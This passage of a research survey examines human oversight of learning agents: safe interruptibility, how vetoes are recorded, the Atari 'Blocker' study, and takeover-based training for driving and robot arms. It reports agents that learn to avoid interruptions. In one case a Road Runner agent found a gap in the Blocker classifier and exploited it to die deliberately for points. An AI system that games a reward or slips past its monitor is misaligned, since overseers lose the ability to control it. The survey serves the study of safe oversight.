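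Orseau and Armstrong had already studied how to stop interruptions from biasing what an agent learns. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy becomes optimal for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. Their model mixes the overseer's policy with the agent's, like the one for robot corrections, but the overseer acts with probability θ · I(s), where I(s) is how likely state s is to call for an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training, because an agent that always loses control in some state can't explore what its own actions do there. They prove that the schedule θ = 1 − 1/√n is sufficient, where n is the number of visits to the state, if exploration shrinks at a matching rate. This limits the probability of interruption to 90 percent after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000.

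They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, which resembles the two paths, one option is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they occur at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to choose an option worth 1.8 that nobody interrupts. Their remedy, Safe Sarsa, updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer has imposed a different action.

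Langlois and Everitt's framework allows more kinds of intervention. Orseau and Armstrong's overseer switches the agent to a fixed alternative policy, while a modification function can respond to the agent's policy in any way, as the overseer with the simulation does. But Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, whereas Langlois and Everitt consider only finite tasks.

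The newer paper also corrects an earlier explanation of why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not. Orseau and Armstrong attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy, which means it can learn about one policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it is following. Leike and colleagues, who designed the original off-switch and whisky tasks, proposed the same explanation for their results.

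An algorithm's response to being overruled depends on the objective it optimizes, not on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they behave differently from virtual Sarsa and from each other. For virtual and empirical Sarsa, the objective depends on which next action the update uses. Safe Sarsa also supports this, since it uses the same update as virtual Sarsa.

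None of the four predictions necessarily applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that led to high returns. Langlois and Everitt tried one, REINFORCE, on a choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The program inverted the agent's preferences, so the actions the agent favoured most were the least likely to be carried out. Evolution strategies learned to propose mostly the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the best two and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work. The gap matters because PPO, the algorithm in the SAILR experiments, is also a policy-gradient method.

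### What the program stores after a veto

In the two-path example, the person at the gate had no effect on the policy Q-learning learned, because the program stored the executed action. The update for ending the episode therefore applied to "stop", and the value of "forward" stayed at 8.

Suppose the program instead stores the proposed action, with the reward and next state that followed. "Forward" now appears to reach the goal half the time and end the episode the other half, so its value falls to 4. The short path is then worth 3, and Q-learning switches to the long one, even though the algorithm and the overseer have not changed.

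Langlois and Everitt note that recording the agent's choices before random actions replace them would solve the whisky problem. Q-learning would then treat the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learn not to drink.

Adding a penalty to the proposed action gives the agent a further reason to avoid interventions, and can lead it to choose a worse path. Suppose the long path took eight moves and was worth only 2. The short path, worth 3 on average, would be the better choice even with the person at the gate. A penalty of 4 points per intervention would reduce the value of "forward" to ½ × 8 + ½ × (−4) = 2 and that of the short path to 1, so the agent would take the long path.

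Storing both records gives "forward" the same penalised value and gives "stop" an accurate one. The extra record is useful when the agent would rarely try the replacement action, such as hard braking, by itself.

The best way to record an overruled action also depends on the learning algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues note that on-policy algorithms are designed to learn from the current policy's data, so training them on a replacement action that the policy did not choose may work poorly. Off-policy algorithms can use such data more easily.

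Their survey also compares 17 general-purpose methods that replace or adjust unsafe actions. Five store the proposed action as it is, six add a penalty, and only two store the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, act only after training or have no entry. The result that Q-learning ignores interventions assumes that the executed action is stored, so it doesn't describe how most of these methods train.

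### When the rule disappears after training

Suppose a rule always replaces "accelerate" with "brake" when a simulated car approaches a stopped truck. Once the rule is removed, the car's behavior depends on what was recorded while the rule was in place.

If the program stored the agent's proposed actions without a penalty, "accelerate" and "brake" both led to braking and earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer either and may now accelerate into the truck. If the program stored the executed actions, the agent learned what braking does but has no data on accelerating in that state. Its value for "accelerate" is still an initial guess or, with a neural network, an extrapolation from other states. If that value is too high, the agent crashes in the same way.

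Penalizing the agent's overruled proposal makes braking look better, so the agent can learn to brake by itself. This is the purpose of SAILR's penalty. Even then, the agent may not keep braking, because a network can forget what it learned earlier in training, as happened in the Atari experiments with Pong.

The same penalty would be a mistake for the warehouse robot, because the rain interruptions are unrelated to the value of fetching boxes. A robot that learned to avoid them would stay indoors even after somebody built a roof. A designer who plans to remove a rule therefore has to decide whether its vetoes mark real dangers that the agent should learn to avoid, or are a side effect of how training happened that it should ignore.

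The problem does not arise if the rule stays on, as the optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues requires. An agent can satisfy the theorem while still proposing dangerous actions, as long as the program replaces each one with a good action. Oh and colleagues acknowledge a practical worry from earlier control research that an agent unaware of the program may keep proposing unsafe actions, causing control to switch back and forth and making the motion jerky.

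Their 2025 experiments on the simulated car also bear on Langlois and Everitt's predictions, because they used neural networks. The model in these experiments includes the safety program in the environment, so the agent's proposals get the credit for whatever follows. The assisted agents' high returns fit the prediction that a learner adapts to a rule when the rule is recorded as part of the task. But all the agents with a safety program used the same algorithm, so the experiments don't show whether deep learning algorithms differ in the ways the simpler ones did.

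### Restricting exploration without changing the best policy

A rule can also mislead an agent by keeping it from ever trying some actions. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when a supervisor can restrict an agent during training and still let it learn the correct Q-values for the unrestricted task. In a known environment with no randomness, the supervisor must allow each action in each state before the goal on at least one permitted route to that state. It may block an action when the agent reaches the state one way if it allows that action when the agent arrives another way.

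Chen's examples use a 4 × 4 grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. One rule forbids two consecutive moves to the right. An agent that has just moved right into the second square of the top row can't move right again. If it gets there by going down, right and up instead, it can then move right. The same is true throughout the grid, so the rule passes the test.

Another rule lets the agent move right only immediately after moving down. The rule fails because no downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right from any of that row's four squares.

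A rule can fail the test and still allow the best route. Under the second rule, the agent can reach the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, by alternating between down and right. But it can't learn the value of moving right along the top row, and a wrong initial guess about those moves could mislead it.

Chen's condition is often too strict for safety rules. A rule that always blocks a step into lava fails this condition because the agent never takes that step, but the best policy doesn't include the step either. It is enough here that a rule never removes the best action in any state, a weaker condition that Abel and colleagues' pruning rule meets. The learning algorithm must then ignore its value estimates for the blocked actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe doing this in Q-learning by taking the maximum in the update only over permitted actions. The agent can then learn the best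 policy without ever stepping into lava, but it still has no reliable value for that step, so it needs the same restriction after training.

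## What happened when people blocked agents' dangerous actions?

Abel and colleagues had proposed training a classifier on a person's vetoes so that the person could stop watching. Saunders and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 on agents learning three Atari games. They wanted each agent to learn its game without any catastrophes, meaning actions the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training.

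### Four and a half hours of blocking

An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to define what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent's paddle must stay away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that shelter it. In Road Runner, where the player's bird flees from a coyote, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

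They chose locally avoidable harms, meaning ones that a different action at the last moment can still prevent. For example, a paddle just above the forbidden zone can move up. An agent about to lose a point in Pong often can't avoid losing it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. With locally avoidable harms, the overseer only has to recognize when harm is about to happen and doesn't need to be good at the game.

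Saunders and Sastry watched the agents themselves, slowing each game down and checking every frame for about four and a half hours. When one of them blocked an action, the program sent a safe action to the game and gave the agent a penalty in place of the reward. It also saved every proposed action, the state it came from, and whether it had been blocked.

The researchers then paused the game and trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on these records. The Blocker gives each proposed action a number between 0 and 1 and vetoes the action if the number exceeds a threshold. Because the researchers considered a missed catastrophe far worse than a false alarm, their method is to start with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raise it until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then took over from the human, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours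 with the Blocker overseeing the agent throughout.

The replacement action and the learning algorithm differed between games. A3C is a policy-gradient method, and Double DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

| Game | Algorithm | Replacement action | No overseer | Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | Always "up" | Over 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | Same move without firing | Over 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
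| Road Runner | A3C | Agent chooses again | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The Pong comparison is lopsided because the ordinary game gives an agent no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen. But Saunders and colleagues also gave the Pong Blocker a harder test, using it on A3C agents with different settings, a Double DQN agent, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

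### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner has a flaw that reinforcement learning agents are known to exploit. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the harder second level. The game's reward therefore conflicts with the overseer's aim of preventing deaths, and blocking these deaths can lower the score of an agent that hasn't mastered the second level.

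An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no overseer. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen, wait in the right-hand corner and let the coyote kill it. That position looked unlike the examples in the Blocker's training data, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't stop the agent.

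Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from one death every 500 frames to one every 10,000.

The failure also shows why a classifier's average accuracy can be misleading here. The agent explores at random, and if a gap in the Blocker leads to more points, the agent learns to use it repeatedly. The agent's main strategy can therefore rely on a Blocker mistake that is very rare in the test data.

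### Did blocking slow the agents' learning?

Saunders and colleagues conclude that blocking prevented simple catastrophes without affecting the agent's learning. However, their published reward curves compare the blocked agent with a penalized agent rather than an unassisted one. A person blocked the penalized agent only during an initial period, after which it received penalties for catastrophes instead. The blocked agent improved faster than the penalized one and ended with much higher reward.

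Some of that gap may come from the penalties rather than better play. In a 2018 extended abstract, Saunders and colleagues plot average rewards for Space Invaders on an axis that runs down to about −400. The game never subtracts points, so the plotted rewards seem to include penalties. In Pong, the researchers made the penalty 46 points larger than the best return any agent achieved, so even an occasional catastrophe would lower the average noticeably.

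The training program also handicapped the Space Invaders baseline by clipping every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for shooting a barrier was no larger than the reward for hitting an invader. This penalty was far too weak to prevent the behaviour, and the plotted total of barrier shots passes 100,000.

*Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, reproduces pages from an earlier draft of the study. In that draft, agents that had to avoid the forbidden zone took longer to master Pong than an agent playing the unmodified game. The blocked agent and the penalty-only agent learned equally fast, but the blocked agent finished with a slightly lower score because the Blocker also blocked some safe moves. In the published version, the blocked agent did better than the penalty-only one. The researchers may have changed the runs or the settings in between.

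The draft result is what we would expect from the veto formula. The bottom of the Pong screen is a fine place for a paddle, so keeping the agent away from it doesn't prevent any lost points and occasionally causes one. In Space Invaders, the rule forbids a strategy some players use, shooting a slit in a barrier and attacking through it. The Double DQN agent did not appear to use this strategy, so the rule didn't put it at a disadvantage.

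A rule helps more when the actions it blocks would reduce the agent's reward. In another test from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an adversary hunted the agent. Without a shield, the agent never learned to avoid capture, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

If researchers raise the threshold until the agent can learn, its success in the Atari games is partly a result of that tuning. The experiments still show that some threshold stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders while letting the agent play well.

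Saunders and colleagues don't say how many training runs the curves are based on. The error bars show standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment. With many runs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, but with three runs it extends 4.3. Without knowing the number of runs, readers can't tell whether a small harm to learning would have been visible. The researchers call the error bars for Road Runner misleading because the agent sometimes gets stuck with a policy that makes it die quickly.

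### Why the agent kept trying forbidden moves

The penalty-only agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the blocked agent likewise still proposed a forbidden move about once in 100,000 frames, or once in 100 games, long after it had mastered the game.

There were two likely causes. A3C's policy is stochastic, meaning that it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it could choose a bad move by chance. Or the network could be forgetting that the move was bad. Saunders and colleagues separated these explanations by switching off the randomness, the learning, or both. They counted the forbidden moves that the agent proposed under the Blocker:

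| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per game (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | Off | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent kept learning made the problem worse, so chance can't be the main cause. Stopping the learning reduced the attempts with or without randomness. The researchers also tracked the probability that the policy assigned to a forbidden move, which kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3 even after the agent had mastered Pong.

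Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of what happens there. Further updates to the network gradually overwrite what it learned about the danger, until the agent tries the move again and gets another penalty. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes the same cycle and proposes a remedy without vetoes. A second network predicts which states lead to catastrophe, and the agent's value estimates are lowered according to the predicted danger. This network trains on a permanent store of dangerous states, so later experience can't replace them.

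The Blocker avoids the cycle because it stops learning before it takes over. It has to stay on while the agent is learning, because the agent may forget how to behave well even after doing so for a million frames.

It is less clear whether an agent is safe once it has finished training. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that the agent should eventually learn not to propose blocked actions and should then be safe to deploy. The zero in the last row of the table is consistent with this, but it comes from a frozen Pong agent with no randomness. Because the probability of a forbidden move drifts widely during training, a policy frozen at a bad moment could behave quite differently.

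### The cost of a person's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as training examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

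The total was low because a new agent attempts catastrophes constantly. After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had begun with an agent that was already this careful, the same formula would give 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. (The draft in Evans's slides puts the later value of ρ at about 10,000, which would mean 11 days.)

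The Blocker takes more work to train when the agent is safer. The same is true when the agent learns quickly, because it soon stops providing examples of dangerous actions.

Examples of rare situations can take a long time to collect. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and after a person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

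This trick may not be available when harms occur only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, and agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about two and a half years to watch them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to such games unless labelling took less human time or the person could take breaks.

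### Cheaper labels and earlier warnings

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the labelling. A person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps in two small gridworlds, and a classifier then took over. Their hybrid agent first learned to predict the results of its actions and used these predictions to plan, before switching to ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared it with a standard policy-gradient agent, and trained both with and without the classifier:

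| Catastrophes during training | 4 × 4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 162 | 188 |
| Standard agent with classifier | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent with classifier | 7 | 22 |

Both kinds of agent learned faster with the classifier. The hybrid agent reached the maximum reward with or without it. The standard agent never reached the maximum in either gridworld.

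The planning phase also produced more useful labels. After 1,000 steps on Island Navigation, a classifier trained on the hybrid agent's behaviour matched the person's decisions 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for one trained on the standard agent's. The better classifier caught every unsafe action in the held-out test, but the hybrid agent still had 22 catastrophes during training with a classifier in place.

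*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to replicating the Atari study. It rebuilt that study's method for five simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, and included unassisted agents. In two of the tasks, the agent must steer a puck to a target without touching a barrier. The puck can stop within a single step in one of these tasks, but needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed in the other.

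The rebuilt method reliably prevented catastrophes only in the version with the quick stop, where the agent could still avoid them at the last moment. In the other four tasks, the veto came too late. The agents in those tasks still had fewer catastrophes than unassisted agents with the same learning algorithm. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their change to the agent's memory, which stored dangerous experiences separately and replayed them often enough to counter forgetting.

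Their own method looks further ahead, using a learned model to simulate up to ten steps of the agent's current policy. A classifier trained on human labels checks each simulated step, and if it predicts a catastrophe, a planning program chooses the next action. The method nearly eliminated catastrophes in both puck tasks, and the agents' returns were similar to or better than those of every alternative in all five tasks.

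The overseer's vetoes help to explain the high returns. A catastrophe lost the agent 100 points and ended the episode, so preventing one could raise the score directly. The new method's changes to how agents explored and were penalised also help to explain the returns. In the task with the quick stop, the new method used the same safety check as the rebuilt Atari method and still learned faster, so the vetoes can't account for that gain.

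Xu and colleagues also tried vetoes without penalties. If an agent ignored the barrier, about a quarter of the puck's trips would cross it, and the agent would average 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 points. The agents trained without penalties scored above 50, but their scores varied more and they never reached the best policy. Xu and colleagues think these agents learned about the barrier only because the classifier sometimes failed to stop them.

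The labelling took three to five hours, similar to the Atari study. To collect examples quickly, the researchers hid the penalty for catastrophes from the agent during this phase and sometimes started it beside the obstacle. The person labelled only contact with the obstacle as unsafe, which took about 0.1 seconds per label, and the model had to infer which earlier actions led to contact.

### Letting the person look away

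Saunders and colleagues suggested that a person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar parts of its environment and return when it reaches a new one. This is difficult because the program that calls the person back must not miss a single new danger.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, the rate at which their algorithm asks for help can approach zero over time while its safety approaches the mentor's.

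*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work with an agent that acts alone when the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. Its guarantees depend on a suitable measure of closeness. For example, an overseer that failed to recognise the Road Runner agent's position in the corner of the screen as new would not have asked for help.

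The Atari study also suggested having people explain why an action is dangerous. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, develop this idea without live blocking, because they consider continuous oversight an infeasible burden. A user drives a car inside a learned simulator, where crashes do no harm, then compares pairs of short clips and can give safety as the reason for a preference. A program turns these answers into a reward model and uses it to plan the car's actions. In experiments with real users, the safety reasons made the car safer in the respects the users had named, but sometimes worsened its performance. Building the simulator still requires recordings of earlier driving.

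Robotics researchers have used records of human interventions to train warning systems. *ValueFormer* (2026) describes a detector trained partly on the moments when an operator took control of a robot. The data came from 134 attempts at one task, with 333 takeovers, and 24 attempts served as the test set. With false alarms held at 5 percent of frames, the detector flagged 35 percent of mistakes before the operator reacted when it was trained on manual labels alone. Adding the takeover records raised that share to 95 percent and increased the median warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds.

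An extra second could let an overseer prevent harms that a last-moment veto would not. But the test defines a mistake as anything that made the operator intervene, so it measures how well the detector predicts the operator's interventions. If the operator overlooks a danger or intervenes needlessly, the detector can score well by making the same error.

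## Does taking over during training produce a better agent?

A takeover gives the agent several of the overseer's steps to learn from, while a veto stops one bad move without showing the agent how to continue. Researchers therefore use takeovers both to prevent accidents during training and to produce agents that perform better once the overseer is gone.

### How a takeover becomes training data

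In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) developed expert-guided policy optimisation (EGPO) for cars in a driving simulator. EGPO uses takeovers in several ways at once. The overseer is an expert policy that already drives well, standing in for a human instructor.

Suppose the car is closing on a truck and the agent proposes to accelerate. One pass through the training loop goes like this:

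1. The program computes how likely the expert would be to accelerate in this state. If the probability is below a threshold η, it rejects the proposal.
2. The expert picks its own action, braking, and the car brakes. The program counts one intervention.
3. The program stores the state, the braking, the reward and the next state in the replay buffer, which holds the experience the agent learns from. It also labels the step as a demonstration.
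4. The agent updates its Q-values on a sample from the buffer, using the rewards that followed each action. In the demonstrated states, the update also raises the value of the expert's action and lowers the values of the actions the agent would choose.
5. The agent shifts its policy towards actions with high Q-values, minus a penalty for actions that are likely to lead to interventions.
6. At the next step the agent proposes another action. It regains control as soon as the expert would be likely enough to choose the same thing.

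Raising and lowering values in the demonstrated states is a form of imitation. If the agent currently values accelerating at 12 and braking at 10, this part of the update narrows the gap between them regardless of the reward that followed.

Without the penalty, an agent could learn to leave the driving to the expert. Suppose the expert earns 100 points per trip and the agent alone earns 40. An agent that always proposes dangerous actions makes the expert drive the whole way and gets 100 points. If each of 100 interventions subtracts 1.5 points, the same trip is worth −50, and the agent scores higher by driving on its own. The program raises the penalty when interventions exceed a set limit per episode and lowers it when they fall below that limit.

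Other methods are simpler. *UniIntervene++* builds on HIL-SERL, a 2025 method by Luo, Xu and colleagues for training robot arms with a person ready to take over. HIL-SERL stores the person's steps both with the agent's own experience and in a separate set of demonstrations. Each update draws on both sets, so the agent revisits corrections more often than ordinary steps. The reward still determines which actions the agent rates highly, so it doesn't have to copy the corrections.

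RLIF, which Luo, Dong and colleagues published in 2024, gives the agent a negative reward when a person starts a takeover. The person only has to recognise that something is going wrong, so their corrections can be mediocre. This suits the people Teegavarapu and colleagues observed. However, those people reacted to stalled progress, so the last action before a takeover may not have caused the problem. Ordinary value updates partly solve this by passing the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an action that reliably leads to a takeover ten steps later still receives about 90 percent of the penalty.

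Proxy value propagation (PVP), a 2023 method from some of the EGPO researchers, does not use the task's reward, so an agent can learn even if nobody has written a reward function. PVP assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the person overruled, then spreads these values to other states. However, nothing in the training encourages the agent to find a better strategy than the ones the person accepts.

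### Three possible sources of gain

An agent trained with takeovers could outperform an unassisted one because the overseer prevented failures. A crash usually ends the episode, so a car that crashes after ten seconds gets no practice at driving the rest of the journey.

The takeovers could also have improved exploration. Once a person has lined up a tube with its port, a robot can practise the insertion, even if it would never have reached that position by trial and error.

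The gain could instead come from extra demonstrations. An agent can learn from a recording of a successful insertion without a human taking over partway through an attempt.

Testing the agent alone excludes the points the overseer earned for it, but the result still combines three effects on learning. The overseer demonstrates what to do, prevents failures, and puts the agent in new situations. To isolate the effect of the demonstrations, an experimenter could give recordings of the overseer's steps to an agent that nobody ever overrides. To remove that effect and keep the other two, the experimenter could let the overseer take over but delete its steps from the training data. The remaining two effects are harder to separate because the same rescue does both.

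### Early results in driving

Peng and colleagues report that EGPO agents were safer than the alternatives during training and afterwards, and needed much less driving to learn. The expert policy was already good at the task, so much of this gain may have come from passing on an existing skill.

They also proved a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later steps discounted:

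ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

Here ε is the expert's chance of an unsafe step, and K is the size of the largest set of actions that the threshold permits. If ε is 0.001, γ is 0.99, η is 0.1 and K is 1, the limit is 0.1 × (1 + 10 + 99) = 11 unsafe steps. The expert driving alone would cause at most 0.1. A higher threshold lowers the limit but gives the agent less freedom to explore. The theorem applies only while the expert is present, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained agent.

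*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) introduced a successor, HACO, in which a person replaces the expert policy. Its agents learned quickly and were safer during training than agents that used ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation. But the finished agents were more cautious than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, driving slowly and often giving way at intersections.

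According to the researchers, this happens because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. If a person takes over only in risky situations, the agent sees mostly emergency driving and little of the faster driving the person would do on an open road. The agent can then learn a habit of driving slowly that the person doesn't have.

### A student that outgrew its teacher

A more recent driving study shows that takeovers can make an agent worse or better depending on how it learns from them. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to move into the rightmost lane of a highway quickly and without crashing. The overseer was a teacher policy trained in a simpler environment, with reward only for distance covered.

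A program scores how closely the car is following or being followed. The score is zero if the gap is at least 1.2 seconds and rises towards 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, 1.2 seconds is 24 metres, so a gap of 12 metres gives a score of 0.5. When the score exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode.

Huang and colleagues added three features to these takeovers:

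- **Weighting** reduces the influence of teacher steps that the student would be unlikely to take.
- **Advice** lowers the value of any action the teacher would be unlikely to choose.
- **An adaptive threshold** gives the student more freedom as it needs fewer takeovers.

They trained each agent for 500,000 steps, using several random seeds (they don't give the number), and tested it over 100 episodes per seed. The results in medium traffic were:

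| Policy | Average reward | Share of episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 1% |
| Unassisted agent (SAC-Lag) | 43.57 | 8% |
| Unassisted agent (PPO-Lag) | 42.54 | 5% |
| Takeovers only | 37.30 | 39% |
| Takeovers and weighting | 41.76 | 21% |
| Takeovers, weighting and advice | 46.99 | 6% |
| Full method | 47.34 | 1% |
| EGPO | 44.55 | 3% |
| Copy of the teacher, trained further | 44.62 | 3% |

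SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag are standard learning algorithms with an adjustable penalty for unsafe driving. SAC-Lag is closer to the student's own algorithm. Compared with SAC-Lag, takeovers alone lowered the average reward by about 6 points and made crashes almost five times as common. The same pattern held in light and heavy traffic.

Huang and colleagues argue that relying too much on a teacher can limit the student's final performance. They also note that the teacher's actions may be safe but inefficient, and that learning from actions very unlike the student's own can be unstable. The long takeovers probably made things worse, because after one close call the teacher drove until the episode ended, and the student got no practice at getting out of danger. That would help explain why the student crashed so often even though the teacher, driving alone, crashed in only 1 percent of episodes.

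The full method scored nearly 4 points more than SAC-Lag and 17 more than the teacher, so an agent can outperform a mediocre teacher. Much of the improvement over plain takeovers came from changes in how the student learned. The advice applies to every action, including those the student takes while in control, so its effect doesn't come from takeovers.

The effects of the three features also overlap. Removing only the advice from the full method lowered the reward by just 0.11 points, and removing only the weighting or only the adaptive threshold lowered it by about a third of a point. Removing all three lowered it by 10 points. Crediting each feature with the increase shown where it first appears in the table would therefore be misleading.

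The last two rows compare two agents that use the same teacher. EGPO lets the teacher take over during training, while the other agent starts as a copy of the teacher and then trains without takeovers. EGPO's reward is higher by about 1 point in light traffic and about 0.6 in heavy traffic, and the two agents' rewards differ by less than 0.1 points in medium traffic. In this task, an agent could get most of what EGPO gained from the teacher without takeovers.

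The full method kept its advantage in a test with recorded traffic from a Californian highway. It averaged 47.64 points and crashed in 9 percent of episodes, compared with 44.89 points and 39 percent for SAC-Lag. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the agent's car, which makes the test less realistic.

The study includes a theorem about how closely takeovers tie the combined return of student and teacher to the teacher's return. The two can differ by at most:

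√2 · (1 − ω) · R · √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward per step, and δ is the smallest probability that the student gives to any action. The share of the disagreement between the two policies that occurs in states where the teacher is in control is ω. It is 1 if the student is never in control in states where the policies disagree.

Suppose R is 1, γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01. The bound is then about 30,350 × (1 − ω), but returns can only range from 0 to 100. The theorem is therefore informative only when ω is above 99.6 percent, which means the teacher is making nearly every decision that matters. It allows a student to do much better than a weak teacher or much worse than a good one.

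### Robots that never succeed without help

Takeovers made the largest difference in tasks where the unassisted agent never earned a reward. In one part of *UniIntervene++*, the researchers trained a robot arm to transfer a ring and fold a towel, rewarding it only for finishing. The overseer is a learned scheduler that can hand control to either of two programs. One steers the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration. The other follows a written plan for the task, which can include reopening the gripper and retrying a grasp. A person can step in if the robot is about to do something unsafe.

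The researchers trained five versions for the same length of time and tested the resulting policies:

| Training | Ring transfer | Towel folding |
|---|---|---|
| No takeovers | 0% | 0% |
| Steering program only | 0% | 0% |
| Written plan only | 50% | 47% |
| Both programs, chosen at random | 75% | 80% |
| Both programs, chosen by the learned scheduler | 88.33% | 85% |

The unassisted agent almost never completed a task by chance, so it had hardly any successes to learn from. Takeovers by the steering program didn't change this. Such help can fail, as it did in one attempt with AutoSERL, a related automated method. The gripper closed without catching the ring, AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the robot carried out the rest of the transfer with nothing in its grip.

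The version with random choices is the most informative because its takeovers didn't depend on whether the agent needed help. It used fixed probabilities to give control to the agent (30 percent), the steering program (50 percent) or the written plan (20 percent), as long as the chosen program could operate in that state. These takeovers still produced most of the gain, so the robot seems to have benefited mainly from reaching successful outcomes, rather than from getting help when it needed it.

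This doesn't show whether exploration or demonstrations mattered more. Removing a program changes both the situations the agent reaches and the steps in its training data, as the researchers acknowledge. An unassisted agent given recordings of the written plan's successes would have been a useful comparison. The researchers also don't report how often the written plan succeeds alone, so it's unclear whether the agent surpassed it.

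### Better robots or less work for people?

Most comparisons in the robot studies are between kinds of takeover, so they can't show whether taking over produces a better agent than not taking over. The original *UniIntervene* study compared three versions of HIL-SERL on five tasks with a robot arm, including inserting a memory module and wiping a whiteboard. In ordinary HIL-SERL, a person decides when to take over and makes the corrections. In the other two versions, a learned program handles many takeovers and a person handles the rest.

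| Who takes over | Average success after training | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Person only (HIL-SERL) | 81% | 34.3% |
| Failure predictor and person | 77% | 24.6% |
| UniIntervene and person | 88% | 14.6% |

The researchers describe the difference between 81 and 88 percent as an improvement of 8.6 percent, which is relative to the lower figure. The difference is seven more successes in 100 test episodes, with 20 episodes for each task. If those episodes were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +17 percentage points. It would be wider if it included the variation between training runs.

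*UniIntervene++* repeated the comparison on another set of five tasks, three of which had the same names as tasks in the first study. This time HIL-SERL and UniIntervene both averaged 83.67 percent. On tube insertion, UniIntervene led HIL-SERL by 10 points in the first study but trailed it by about 12 in the second. The two sets of results may not be fully independent, because UniIntervene's human-control figures for tube insertion and whiteboard wiping are identical in both.

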